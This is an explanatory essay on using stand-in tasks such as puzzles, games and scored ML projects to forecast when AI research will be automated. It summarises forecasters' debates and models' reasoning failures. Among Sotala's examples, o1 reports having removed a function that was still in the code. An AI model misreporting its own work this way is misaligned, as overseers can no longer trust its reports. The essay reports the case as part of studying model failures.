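# Stand-in tasks for AI research automation: what to test language-model agents on, and what their failures show

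## Why test agents on something easier than research

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model itself only produces text, so a program around it reads each output, carries out the action it contains, such as running code, opening a file or searching the web, and feeds the result back to the model as text. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. The surrounding program, called the *harness*, also supplies the agent's instructions and any memory it keeps between steps. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex are examples of agents.

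AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits that work into four stages: thinking up and ranking research ideas; designing experiments, which includes writing the code and gathering the data; running them, sometimes across many machines; and analysing the results. Its definition of automation covers anything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage. The far end of that range is *full* automation, where no step needs a human.

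### Why forecasters do not simply wait for it

The date of full automation matters because of a feedback loop described in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). AI systems that are good at AI research add to the research workforce, which builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. It is unknown whether the loop would accelerate out of control. Diminishing returns, scarce computing power and training runs that last for months could all slow it, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. But laws and institutional safeguards can take years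 to set up, so a government that starts only once the loop is visibly under way may well finish too late.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, had made much the same complaint in January 2025, in a comment on the forum post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* A sceptic had said he would change his mind if AI founded a new field of science. Kokotajlo replied that by the time anyone observed this, there would probably be little time left to do anything about it.

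The event might also pass unnoticed. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the first point at which AI systems could make any headway in AI research without any humans "adequacy". She expects this point to be hard to notice, because no company would bother to hand its research to systems that could only just manage it.

Earlier and lesser events are easier to watch for and can be more useful to know about. The forum post *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* argues that, for some decisions, the order in which lower levels of capability arrive and the gaps between them matter more than the date of the last one. Forecasters also take such events into account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from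 2018 to 2024. Their estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

### Stand-in tasks

A *stand-in task* is a task that is easier than autonomous research and that forecasters use as evidence about how near such research is. For example, a tester might give an agent labelled photographs, one computer and eight hours to train the most accurate image classifier it can. Machine-learning engineers do similar work, but the agent's task is easier because someone else has already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

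The classifier is also a *scored task*, meaning that a program can grade the result. No program can grade the answer to an *open-ended research question*, such as why a training method that works on small models stops working on large ones, and the agent must also decide what evidence would answer it. Scored tasks are cheap to run and their results are hard to dispute, but they leave out much of the job. Real research has ambiguous objectives and longer projects, and it can take a long time to learn whether an apparent improvement was real. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that raw scores can show that research automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is.

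A stand-in task is useful as a warning if it is *hard but near*, meaning that current agents mostly fail it but should succeed at it some time before research is fully automated. A task meets this description only for a time, because models improve. A three-hour programming job was a fair example in January 2025, when one commenter under *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* judged that the best public models matched professional coders on tasks of about an hour but would do badly on one that took an employee three. The research organisation METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by 2026 METR put the time horizon of the model Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

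A test score can overstate or understate what an agent can do. To check for overstatement, a test's makers can use *held-out tasks*, which are of the same kind and difficulty as the published ones but are kept from developers and out of training data. Suppose a puzzle-maker writes 200 puzzles, publishes 100, and runs the other 100 only on her own machines. If an agent solves 90 of the published puzzles and 30 of the held-out ones, the likely cause is *contamination*, the presence of a test's tasks or answers, or close copies of them, in the model's training data. A score can also be too low because of insufficient *elicitation*, the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and budget to get a model's best performance. A model that fails with a clumsy harness and an hour to work may pass with a better harness and a day.

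### Three targets that people confuse

"Automating research" with AI can mean speeding up human researchers, automating engineering, or automating the whole research process. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A tool can speed researchers up a great deal without being able to replace any of them. Cotra compares this to farming. Without machinery, modern yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but if nobody could do farm work, output would drop to nothing. The work AI can't speed up also limits the overall gain. If AI makes a researcher ten times faster at half of her work, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it did, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if AI made her a thousand times faster at that half, the overall speed-up would be less than 2. A tenfold speed-up needs AI to take over at least nine-tenths of the work, unless people drop or rearrange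 the slow parts, which in practice they may.

Even a true tenfold speed-up of labour need not make AI progress ten times faster, because experiments also need computing power. The forum post *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore defines its levels by how much AI systems speed up labour alone, after companies have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit them into their work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a list of more than sixty research tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, draws a related distinction between two trends to follow: the share of tasks that AI automates and the help that researchers get on each task.

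Stand-in tasks are poorly suited to this first target. Testing an agent alone reveals little about how much faster a person works with it, and Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how AI affects the pace of AI development. Someone has to measure that effect inside the companies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls such measurement hard but doable, and its author would shorten his timelines substantially if the measured speedup were much higher than he expects.

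Automating engineering, which means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training of models, is a separate goal. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls this goal the "Automated Coder", meaning full automation of coding. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* calls it the "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A company could have either and still depend on people for *research taste*, the skill of judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

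The whole research process includes that judgement. Definitions of this last target vary in strictness:

- AI 2027 uses "superhuman AI researcher" for a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies.
- Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* supposes that a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed.
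- Cotra, on Planned Obsolescence, asks what would happen if the leading AI company fired all its technical staff. If its progress slowed by less than 25%, she counts its research as fully automated.

Cotra's version is looser than the sense of "full" given above, since it leaves room for humans who still contribute something.

People disagree about how far apart the engineering target and the whole-process target are. In the January 2025 thread, one commenter argued that AI research is limited mostly by taste and computing power, so AI short of general intelligence might at most double its pace. Another answered that most of the labour is engineering, and that people with relevant experience tend to rate fast execution at least as highly as taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate the two skills. The disagreement matters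 for choosing a stand-in task because, if taste is the scarce skill, an agent could pass every coding test and the date of full automation would remain about as uncertain as before.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

The value of a test result depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is the result's probability if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. To use the ratio, a forecaster converts her starting probability into odds (20% becomes 1 to 4), multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the product back into a probability.

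Here is an example with invented numbers. A forecaster gives a 20% chance that full research automation is within two years ("near"). She picks a stand-in task and judges that today's best agent would pass it with probability 95% if automation is near, and 40% if it is not. Over 1,000 imaginary cases, her beliefs amount to this:

| | Agent passes | Agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation is near | 190 | 10 | 200 |
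| Automation is not near | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Total | 510 | 490 | 1,000 |

If the agent fails, automation is near in only 10 of 490 cases, or about 2%. If it passes, automation is near in 190 of 510 cases, or about 37%. The likelihood ratios give the same answers. A failure has probability 5% if automation is near and 60% if it is not, a ratio of 1 to 12, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 1 to 48. For a pass, the ratio is 95 to 40, or a little under 2.4.

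A failure lowers the forecaster's probability by 18 percentage points and a pass raises it by 17, but the failure changes the odds much more, dividing them by twelve, while the pass multiplies them by less than two and a half. She can nearly drop the hypothesis after a failure, but still thinks it more likely false than true after a pass. This is because success on the task is close to necessary for research automation but far from sufficient. Agents that are close to doing all of AI research should almost always manage something much easier, so a failure would be very surprising if automation were near. A pass would not be very surprising either way.

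The history of such tests supports a high figure, although 40% may look generous to agents that are nowhere near automating research. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* notes that people once treated chess as a proxy for thinking and the bar exam as a proxy for practising law. Search programs with some rules for evaluating positions played excellent chess without any general ability to reason, and GPT-4 passed the bar exam without the memory and reliability that a lawyer needs.

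A pass would be stronger evidence than a failure if agents almost never passed the task unless automation was near, even if many failed it when automation *was* near. If the chance of a pass were 60% when automation is near and 5% when it isn't, instead of 95% and 40%, a pass would raise the same starting estimate of 20% to 75%, while a failure would lower it only to about 10%. Founding a new field of science is such a task, but as Kokotajlo pointed out, convincing passes tend to come late.

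A failure is less informative the more often agents would fail even with automation near. If poor elicitation raised that failure rate from 5% to 30%, and the other figures stayed the same, the forecaster would put the chance that automation is near at 11% after a failure, rather than 2%. The tests also stop being reassuring once agents pass them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work could no longer support the claim, because its models had reached the top of the scale. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

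The following cases start with small planning puzzles, move through grid puzzles, hidden-rule games and machine-learning projects that a program can score, and end with open-ended research questions. Later cases resemble research more closely, and their results are harder to grade.

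## Milestones proposed by forecasters who disagreed

A stand-in task is most useful to people who disagree about timelines if they settle beforehand what each will conclude from the result. Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and Cotra looked for such tasks in late 2023, in a three-hour written dialogue that its moderator, Oliver Habryka, published as *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, Erdil at Epoch AI and Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Habryka asked when AI systems would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

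### A new genre of video game in an hour

Cotra proposed a test to Erdil. Developers would train an AI system to learn video games, giving it a game it had never seen in each round of training and rewarding it for its score. These games would all be platformers, point-and-click adventures or visual novels. The developers would then give it a first-person shooter, a genre it had never played. Cotra asked whether Erdil would change his forecast if, in 2025, he saw the system become decent at the shooter after about an hour of playing it. He answered that he would probably move substantially towards her view.

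The test combines two abilities. *In-context learning* means learning from what the model sees as it works, without further training. *Transfer* means applying what it learned in one setting to a very different one. Cotra's standard for transfer was the human brain, which evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but can also build rockets and run companies. Language models had nothing like this range. She expected the gap to cause many small failures whenever a model had to understand a development that was new to it and respond intelligently, as researchers do all the time.

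Erdil doubted that AI would speed up AI development much, and weak transfer was one of his main reasons. He expected the systems of the early 2030s to be excellent at some things and strangely incompetent at others. As research engineers, they might lose track of a long chain of reasoning, fail to debug complicated code that ran too slowly, or misjudge which research directions were promising.

Cotra did not think research automation required good transfer. She expected the first systems that could replace AI engineers to be trained directly on coding and AI research, and to be good at little else. She compared them to grizzly bears, which are born with instincts for catching salmon. She leaned slightly towards thinking that human-level transfer would not arrive within a decade. If an agent had passed her video-game test, she would have moved towards Kokotajlo's timelines, but she would have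 learned little from a failure, because an agent could fail the test even when automation was near.

Kokotajlo's timeline would hardly have changed either way, since he thought fast, cheap engineering would accelerate research even without good transfer. Habryka writes in his introduction that a leap in transfer would shorten all three forecasters' timelines, but the closing summary in Cotra and colleagues, which all three approved, lists Kokotajlo as an exception.

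Later tests only approximate Cotra's. SIMA, an agent that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, played an unfamiliar game almost as well as a version trained on that game alone, but its tasks lasted ten seconds at most. ARC-AGI-3, on which scores rose steeply during 2026, also uses unfamiliar games, but they are much simpler than a first-person shooter. Today's general-purpose models have been trained on text about every popular genre. A developer would have to keep shooters out of the training data to run the test as Cotra described it, and playing well would show much less if the model had been trained on thousands of guides to shooters.

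Cotra changed her mind anyway, for another reason: around the start of 2025 she wrote that her timelines had shortened substantially because agents were improving almost twice as fast as she had expected on tasks of a few hours. She had helped to fund a set of agent tests soon after the dialogue and had expected agents to reach the top of them during 2026, but they seemed on course to do it in early 2025. One reader objected that on CyBench, a set of computer-security challenges, every model in a recent evaluation had failed all ten attempts at almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, and that ordinary specialists would need much longer.

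Cotra had also been too optimistic about personal assistants. She had expected one that could book flights and restaurants to appear before agents could do hour-long coding tasks, but none had. She reasoned that if such assistants would have been evidence for short timelines, their absence must be at least some evidence for long ones. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a world with superintelligence by 2027 would have had good personal assistants in 2024. Many people strongly believe that it would. Cotra was unsure, and she thought Kokotajlo hardly believed it at all. She wrote that her timelines would have matched his if the assistants had arrived along with the faster test results.

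Erdil changed his forecast less, moving his median estimate for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years away to 30. He conceded that AI had far exceeded his expectations in mathematics and revenue, but he thought that coherence over long contexts, planning and the ability to act independently were improving at about the rate he had predicted. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that he held much the same view in 2025, while his colleague Matthew Barnett was more hopeful that larger models and new training methods would soon fix these weaknesses. Unexpected progress in mathematics had never been the kind of evidence Erdil was waiting for. He had guessed in the dialogue that AI might reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and an unreleased OpenAI model did so in July 2025, after less than two.

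### Probabilities for a scenario, given in advance

Kokotajlo also wrote a six-stage story of fast progress and asked, at each stage, for the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if everything up to that stage had happened. His own forecast was slower than the story by a year or more.

| If this has happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
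| Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can also operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a popular agent built on it that writes and debugs code unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: an agent that keeps learning on the job and that millions treat as a co-worker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
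| Early 2026: a version that does basically all of its developer's AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% depends on how he read one sentence, so it is a less sharp test of his view than it looks. He took "doing all the work" to mean running an entire AI company, which he thought no system short of AGI could do. If the AI did only the research, he said, his probability would rise a little or not at all. He also warned that the stages were so vague that people would struggle to agree on whether they had happened.

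He later said that this prediction had come true. When Kokotajlo returned to the dialogue after the end of 2025, he judged that the world had roughly reached the stage he had placed in mid-2025, a few months late and without true continual learning. Another participant pointed out that, by their own figures, the three should now put the probability of AGI within about two and a half years at 90%, 75% and 30%, and that all of them seemed to be lower. Erdil replied that he could not remember what he had imagined when he wrote 30%, but that it must have been more impressive than this. He said progress had been faster than in about three-quarters of the futures he had thought possible in 2023, but would have had to be faster than in nine-tenths of them to justify 30%.

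So giving numbers did not commit the forecasters to anything. If the milestone is described vaguely, a forecaster who wrote "30% if this happens" can later decide in good faith that "this" meant something more.

### The non-coder's wager

Kokotajlo and Erdil found a narrower milestone over dinner. Kokotajlo trained as a philosopher and does not code, but he has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, such as tests for dangerous abilities in models. A few engineers could build and run most of them for him. He asked when AI assistants could replace those engineers. He would still design the experiments and interpret the results, while the assistants would discuss the plan with him, write the code and debug it.

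Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15 years. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo would move towards Erdil's if it did not. Kokotajlo called this a possible bet, though he mentioned no money, and asked Erdil to confirm the summary.

Either outcome would be informative, though not equally so. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone with Kokotajlo's view gives the event a 60% chance within four years and someone with Erdil's gives it 10%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 6 to 1 in Kokotajlo's favour. If it does not, the probabilities are 40% and 90%, a ratio of 2.25 to 1 in Erdil's favour. An onlooker who initially gave the two views equal odds would put 86% on Kokotajlo's if the event happened and 31% if it did not.

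A single person can also judge the task from his own work, without access to an AI company. The task covers engineering, while Kokotajlo keeps the part of the job that needs research taste, so a win for him would not settle whether AI has one of the weaknesses Erdil predicted.

The four years had not run out by October 2026, even counting from the dialogue itself. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering) is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's side. It describes agents that completed software projects that would take people months or years. In one, Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, almost entirely without help. The report tentatively estimates that in March 2026 the 50% time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks was between a month and several years, provided the agent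 could spend about as much as a person would cost.

Experiments are often harder to check than compilers. A test can show whether a compiler translates a program correctly. But an experiment can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing because of a bug in how it prepares the data, and an employer who cannot read code may never notice. Based on Redwood's evidence, Kokotajlo likely wins on writing code, but it is less certain that he could trust the results. In his later comments on the dialogue, he discusses his scenario at length but does not claim to have won the bet.

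### Ruthenis and the template hypothesis

In January 2025, the sceptic Thane Ruthenis proposed a new field of science as a milestone in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He also listed four weaknesses that seemed to persist in AI models: they produced no real innovations, were unreliable, did badly on unfamiliar problems, and benefited far less than people do from extra working time.

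Ruthenis offered a single explanation for all four. A person solving a hard problem builds a detailed model of that particular problem and corrects it until it fits. A language model, he suggested, retrieves the closest match from an enormous store of solved problems and fills in the details. He compared this to covering an irregular shape with paper cut-outs instead of colouring it in with a pencil. With enough cut-outs the fit can be very close, but more complicated shapes need vastly more of them.

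He applied the same idea to working independently. On his account, models also store *agency templates*, which are patterns for how to go about a task, such as when to plan, when to test and when to start again. Training models to reason at length gives them more and longer templates, but an agent can stay on course only as long as its templates last.

This is why he thought that tasks of a fixed length could not refute his hypothesis. An agent that completes a two-hour job may have a general ability to stay on course, or it may have a two-hour template, and the same is true of a two-week job. Passing a longer task only raises the minimum length that the templates would need to have.

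Kokotajlo began his reply with the list, attributing both unreliability and the poor use of extra time to a lack of "agency skills" such as planning and noticing that one is stuck. He thought the lack of innovations might have the same cause, because inventing something takes a long stretch of independent work. He attributed weakness on unfamiliar problems to the models having practised them less, and noted that people are also worse at what they have not practised.

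He also denied that progress on these skills had been close to zero. If GPT-2 were four standard deviations below the average person at innovation, GPT-3 three, GPT-4 two, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 one, an observer waiting for a real innovation would have seen none and concluded that nothing was changing. He also asked whether retrieving templates and modelling a problem afresh differed only in degree. If so, newer models had probably moved closer to modelling problems afresh. If not, he wanted to know what in their design or training prevented them from learning the better method, since training on hard mathematics ought to reward it. Ruthenis said he was not sure, but suggested that early training might fix the habit of retrieval too deeply for later training to undo, or that the architecture might be the cause.

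Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about progress, because Ruthenis's evidence fits steady improvement below a threshold as well as it fits no improvement. But that doesn't show that the improvement will reach the human level, so they looked for something they would predict differently.

One milestone Kokotajlo suggested was a model that could match Ruthenis on almost any particular mathematics problem or puzzle, including ones new to both, rather than only on average. Ruthenis did not answer this suggestion directly, but he had already said that anything less than a new field of science was too easy to fake with templates. A puzzle that takes a person an afternoon is also a task of fixed length.

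Ruthenis then proposed a milestone of his own, about how performance grows rather than how high it is. It has three conditions:

- The difficulty of the research problems that a model can solve keeps rising, more or less without limit, as the model gets more *serial* computation, meaning a longer single line of work in which each step builds on the last.
- Serial computation helps much more than *parallel* computation, meaning many separate attempts at once.
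- The human attention required stays constant or grows very slowly.

He added the second condition because a model can raise its score by making more attempts, even if it can't correct its own course. OpenAI's model o3 may have achieved some of its best results this way, by sampling thousands of attempts at a problem and giving the most common answer.

Kokotajlo asked whether a result in mathematics would serve as a milestone, such as a model that solves easy olympiad problems after about a million words of reasoning and a fair share of research-level problems after a billion. Ruthenis said it would not, because a model could spend a billion words proposing, checking and discarding proofs without any strategy. He would accept a similar result on METR's agent tasks, or samples of the model's reasoning that showed it approaching the mathematics strategically. Kokotajlo pointed out that published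 samples already seemed to contain more than blind search. Ruthenis agreed, but did not find them strategic enough to make good use of a billion words.

His milestone is more discriminating than a single pass, but in practice nobody can observe growth without limit. A tester can give an agent ten times the computation, then a hundred times, and check whether the curve is still rising at the largest budget available. A defender of templates can always say that the curve would have flattened at a slightly larger budget.

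The last proposal was the closest to real research. Kokotajlo would give an AI system his documents on an AI safety research agenda. The system would carry out the agenda on its own, apart from a 20-minute talk with him each day, and then write up the results. Ruthenis expected this at about the same time as his own milestone, but more likely after it than before, because researchers might demonstrate the right kind of growth well before anyone could afford to run a model for weeks. If it came earlier, he would count it as some evidence that AI could accelerate AI research. It would not show that language models could reach general intelligence, because a project of a few weeks was again a fixed length.

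That distinction matters for forecasting research automation rather than general intelligence. If long templates are enough for most AI research, Ruthenis could be right about how models work while Kokotajlo is right about the date. Kokotajlo himself said the hypothesis had little bearing on whether AI could make research five times faster, the milestone he wanted to predict first.

The hypothesis still had support after results that might have counted against it. Ruthenis had said that o3 or GPT-5 could break it. In mid-2025, after GPT-5 came out, a forum commenter arguing from the same theory still gave it about 80%. He expected time horizons to pass eight hours by 2027 and perhaps by early 2026, which they did. He did not know at what length templates would fail, but guessed less than a month. Redwood's estimate for easily checked software already starts at a month. This counts against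 his guess, but less against the theory, because these are the tasks where an agent can keep testing and discarding ideas until one works.

Agents had not met the research-agenda milestone in public trials. By mid-2026 they could do all the engineering for a research question, but the people who had posed the questions rejected the results. A reader who returned to the thread after October 2025 thought models had improved on two of the four weaknesses Ruthenis had identified. They were far more reliable, though still brittle, and had made great progress on unfamiliar problems, especially in mathematics. But the reader thought that their taste was still poor and that extra working time still brought sharply diminishing returns. Judging by these impressions, Ruthenis's own milestone had not been met either.

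### Newman's indicators

Steve Newman wrote the post under which that exchange took place. He did not look for one decisive task. He described the slowest and the fastest paths to AGI that he could defend, and listed the differences that the public would be able to see. By AGI he meant AI that could replace people at more than 95% of economic activity at a competitive cost. These were the signs of the fast path:

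- **Reasoning:** models that reason step by step make at least one more major advance in 2025, and the methods behind them begin to work on tasks without clear right answers.
- **Work beyond the chat window:** a model can, for example, draft a marketing campaign by searching a company's own files for the product, the audience and past results.
- **Robustness:** systems make fewer silly mistakes and are harder to trick.
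- **Agents:** many people use agents on the open internet, with coherent plans that last for hours and seem likely to stretch to months.
- **Long tasks:** users hand over longer and longer jobs and find them worth the wait and the cost.
- **Ordinary users:** AI adapts to a workplace as a new employee would, so that adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts.
- **Scale:** a larger model improves on many fronts at once, preferably before the end of 2025.
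- **Spending:** investment in data centres keeps growing geometrically.
- **Breakthroughs:** at least one a year matches the arrival of reasoning models, probably including a way for models to keep learning after training.

Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI sped up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see it. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the listed signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Even on that path, he had trouble imagining AGI in less than four years.

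Several of these signs measure adoption, which can lag for reasons unrelated to ability. Newman allowed for this by not counting regulation or inertia in the wider economy as evidence of slow progress unless it also held back AI development. A missing sign on his list is therefore weaker evidence than a failed test. The term "major progress" is also as open to dispute as Kokotajlo's stages were.

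By 2026, agents had become co-workers for many programmers, but one participant in the later discussion of Kokotajlo's scenario said that he still used models mostly as chatbots in his own job and household affairs. Models also lacked continual learning. Kokotajlo noted that companies were updating their models about once a month, and that researchers at Anthropic expected to solve the problem within the year.

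In reply to the reader who had reviewed Ruthenis's list, Newman wrote that the world was closer to his own fast path than to his slow one. He placed it in what his original post had called an "awkward intermediate period", when AI is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding but still limited at work such as setting a research agenda. He thought models still lacked taste and high-level judgement, and that the most impressive results seemed to be confined to certain kinds of problem or to lack something important, such as a deep insight to go with a proof.

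## Sliding-tile puzzles and other small planning puzzles

Ruthenis's template hypothesis also drew support from tasks much smaller than a research agenda. Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) describes various simple tasks that leading models failed. One was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three grid. A piece can move into an empty square above, below or beside it, and the solver must reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

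| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

The shortest solution takes 15 moves. Even if nothing were in the way, Sun, Snake and Star would need two moves each to reach their targets, and Leaf, Bell and Flower would need three each. That adds up to 15, so no solution can be shorter, and 15-move solutions exist.

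Sotala gave the puzzle to five models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did several rounds of checking in its written reasoning, but its answer still contained an illegal move, and pieces vanished from its diagrams and reappeared later. When he asked about the move, Claude reworded the description but left the move illegal. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each moved a piece diagonally at least once. GPT-4.5 said the minimum was 30 moves and gave no argument beyond saying that it had reasoned carefully.

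Claude did solve the puzzle after Sotala first asked it how to find the shortest solution to a puzzle of this type. Claude named a suitable search algorithm, and when he then gave it the same puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. Sotala had often seen models describe the right method when asked, but fail to use it when simply given the problem.

His other examples, some of them collected from other people, were just as ordinary:

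- Claude, told to coach a user and ask exactly one question at a time, kept asking several.
- OpenAI's o1 lost at tic-tac-toe again and again to the same double threat, within one conversation. In the last game it conceded when it was one move from winning.
- o1 reported that it had removed an outdated function from a program, but the function was still there.
- In a story, Claude had a character touch an object in her pocket after she had left the jacket in a closet.

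Sotala was certain that a little training on any of these tasks would fix the problem, but he was surprised that models which did so well on much harder problems needed it at all. He thought they were applying familiar patterns without noticing that the patterns did not fit, much as Ruthenis had suggested. In *Kaj's shortform feed*, he wrote that models are general in what developers can train them to do, but not in what they can learn while working. He expected their scores to keep rising wherever a program could generate and check endless examples, but expected few original results elsewhere. He thought AGI would need at least a few more breakthroughs.

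### Whether a later pass counts

Sotala also wrote that if future models passed every test he had described, this would be no evidence at all that they could reach AGI. This can't be right as a general rule, because if failing a test is evidence for his view, passing it must be evidence against it. A hypothesis that predicts more failures than its rival also predicts fewer passes.

Once the tests are public, though, a company can train on them, which changes the probabilities. If a trained model would pass 95% of the time whether or not AGI needs new breakthroughs, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, thinks companies routinely do this kind of training. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports his 2024 argument that they fine-tune models to avoid well-known mistakes, but that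 the same kind of mistake returns when the prompt changes slightly.

This explanation does not fit every pass. One commenter gave the sliding puzzle to o1, which solved it by writing and running a search program. o1 is very unlikely to have trained on Sotala's post, because it was available before he published it; his examples include games of tic-tac-toe that o1 lost. Its pass is some evidence against his view, but the evidence is modest, because this was a single puzzle and the program kept track of the pieces, which the other models had failed to do correctly.

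Held-out tasks of similar complexity would be a better test of his view. The tester would need to choose many different kinds of simple task before anyone saw a result. The variety matters because training on sliding puzzles also helps with new sliding puzzles. Good results across these tasks would count against his view, even if the model had practised all his published examples.

Some people already keep collections like this. Sotala quotes someone who had written ten logic puzzles about two years earlier to measure progress towards AGI. DeepSeek's model solved two and o3-mini solved three. The puzzle writer believed that most smart readers of the forum would solve all ten, given enough time, but had never checked. Varying known problems is less demanding, and *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses this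 method.

When challenged, Sotala restated his prediction that models would learn the tasks on his list but still show puzzling weaknesses in important tasks they had not trained on. A later comment on his post fits this prediction. Claude Opus 4 was checking whether a coach's messages kept to a maximum of ten sentences, and it repeatedly marked messages as too long because they had fewer than ten. In October 2025, the forum post *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* still cited Sotala's examples as a sign that models work from templates. But people post strange failures far more often than ordinary successes, so a prediction of more strange failures is almost bound to come true. A proper test would also count the successes.

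### Unreliable or incapable

A model that makes occasional mistakes can look like one that lacks the ability to solve a puzzle. A commenter on Sotala's post argued that the evidence did not yet show whether models had a basic inability to generalise or were unreliable but would keep improving. A model that gets each move right 95% of the time completes a 15-move solution without a mistake only 46% of the time. At 99% per move, it succeeds 86% of the time, so a small gain in per-move accuracy can look like a sudden new ability.

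The same commenter had earlier collected the strongest challenges he could find to the idea that language models reason generally. Four months later, models did much better on them. He thought difficulty keeping track of a game board was one of the weaknesses that ordinary progress would fix, especially if models could use conventional computer storage. He also called for tests with randomised content, because fixed tests leak into training data.

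Another commenter tried the sliding puzzle himself, using only typed text. He kept losing track of the pieces, and once forgot that he had already moved the Star piece. He eventually found a 15-move solution, but was only 80% confident in it. Someone else doubted that an average person could show that a solution was the shortest. Sotala agreed, but replied that nobody needs mathematics to see that a move is illegal once someone points it out.

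Seth Herd, who writes about language-model agents, objected that people generalise badly too. Students who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to apply what they learned when its names and appearance change. People make up for this by thinking carefully and remembering their conclusions. Herd expected models to do the same through add-on memory and training in reasoning, and he thought neither needed a breakthrough.

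Sotala had been 70% confident that models trained to reason at length would not alter the overall picture. While answering a commenter, he tried to imagine how such models could overcome the failures and realised that they could learn to check whether anything they had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail. He then cut his confidence to 30% at most, without any new test results.

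Later trials by readers had mixed results. GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, but its reasoning version blocked the double threat and won. At chess, o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves, while the older GPT-4o played 24 good moves before it lost track of the board. These were single games, so they are weak evidence of how often each model would succeed.

### The 8-puzzle

The *8-puzzle*, a close relative of Sotala's puzzle, allows much larger trials. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap on a three-by-three grid. The solver slides tiles into the gap until the numbers run from 1 to 8 in reading order, with the gap at the bottom right.

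There are 362,880 ways to arrange the tiles and the gap, but only half of them can reach the goal. We can see why by reading the tiles row by row, skipping the gap, and counting the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one. Sliding a tile sideways doesn't change the count. Sliding it up or down moves it past two others, so the count stays the same or changes by two. The solved board has no such pairs, so every position that can reach it has an even number of them. Swapping tiles 7 and 8 on the solved board creates one such pair, so the resulting puzzle can't be solved.

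That leaves 181,440 solvable positions, none more than 31 moves from the goal. A computer can work outward from the solved board, listing the two positions one move away, then the four that are two moves away, and so on until it has them all. A tester then knows the shortest solution to every position, so she can draw a random puzzle of whatever difficulty she wants. She can grade an answer by replaying the moves. Random puzzles protect against memorised answers, but a developer can still give a model practice by generating the same positions and training on them.

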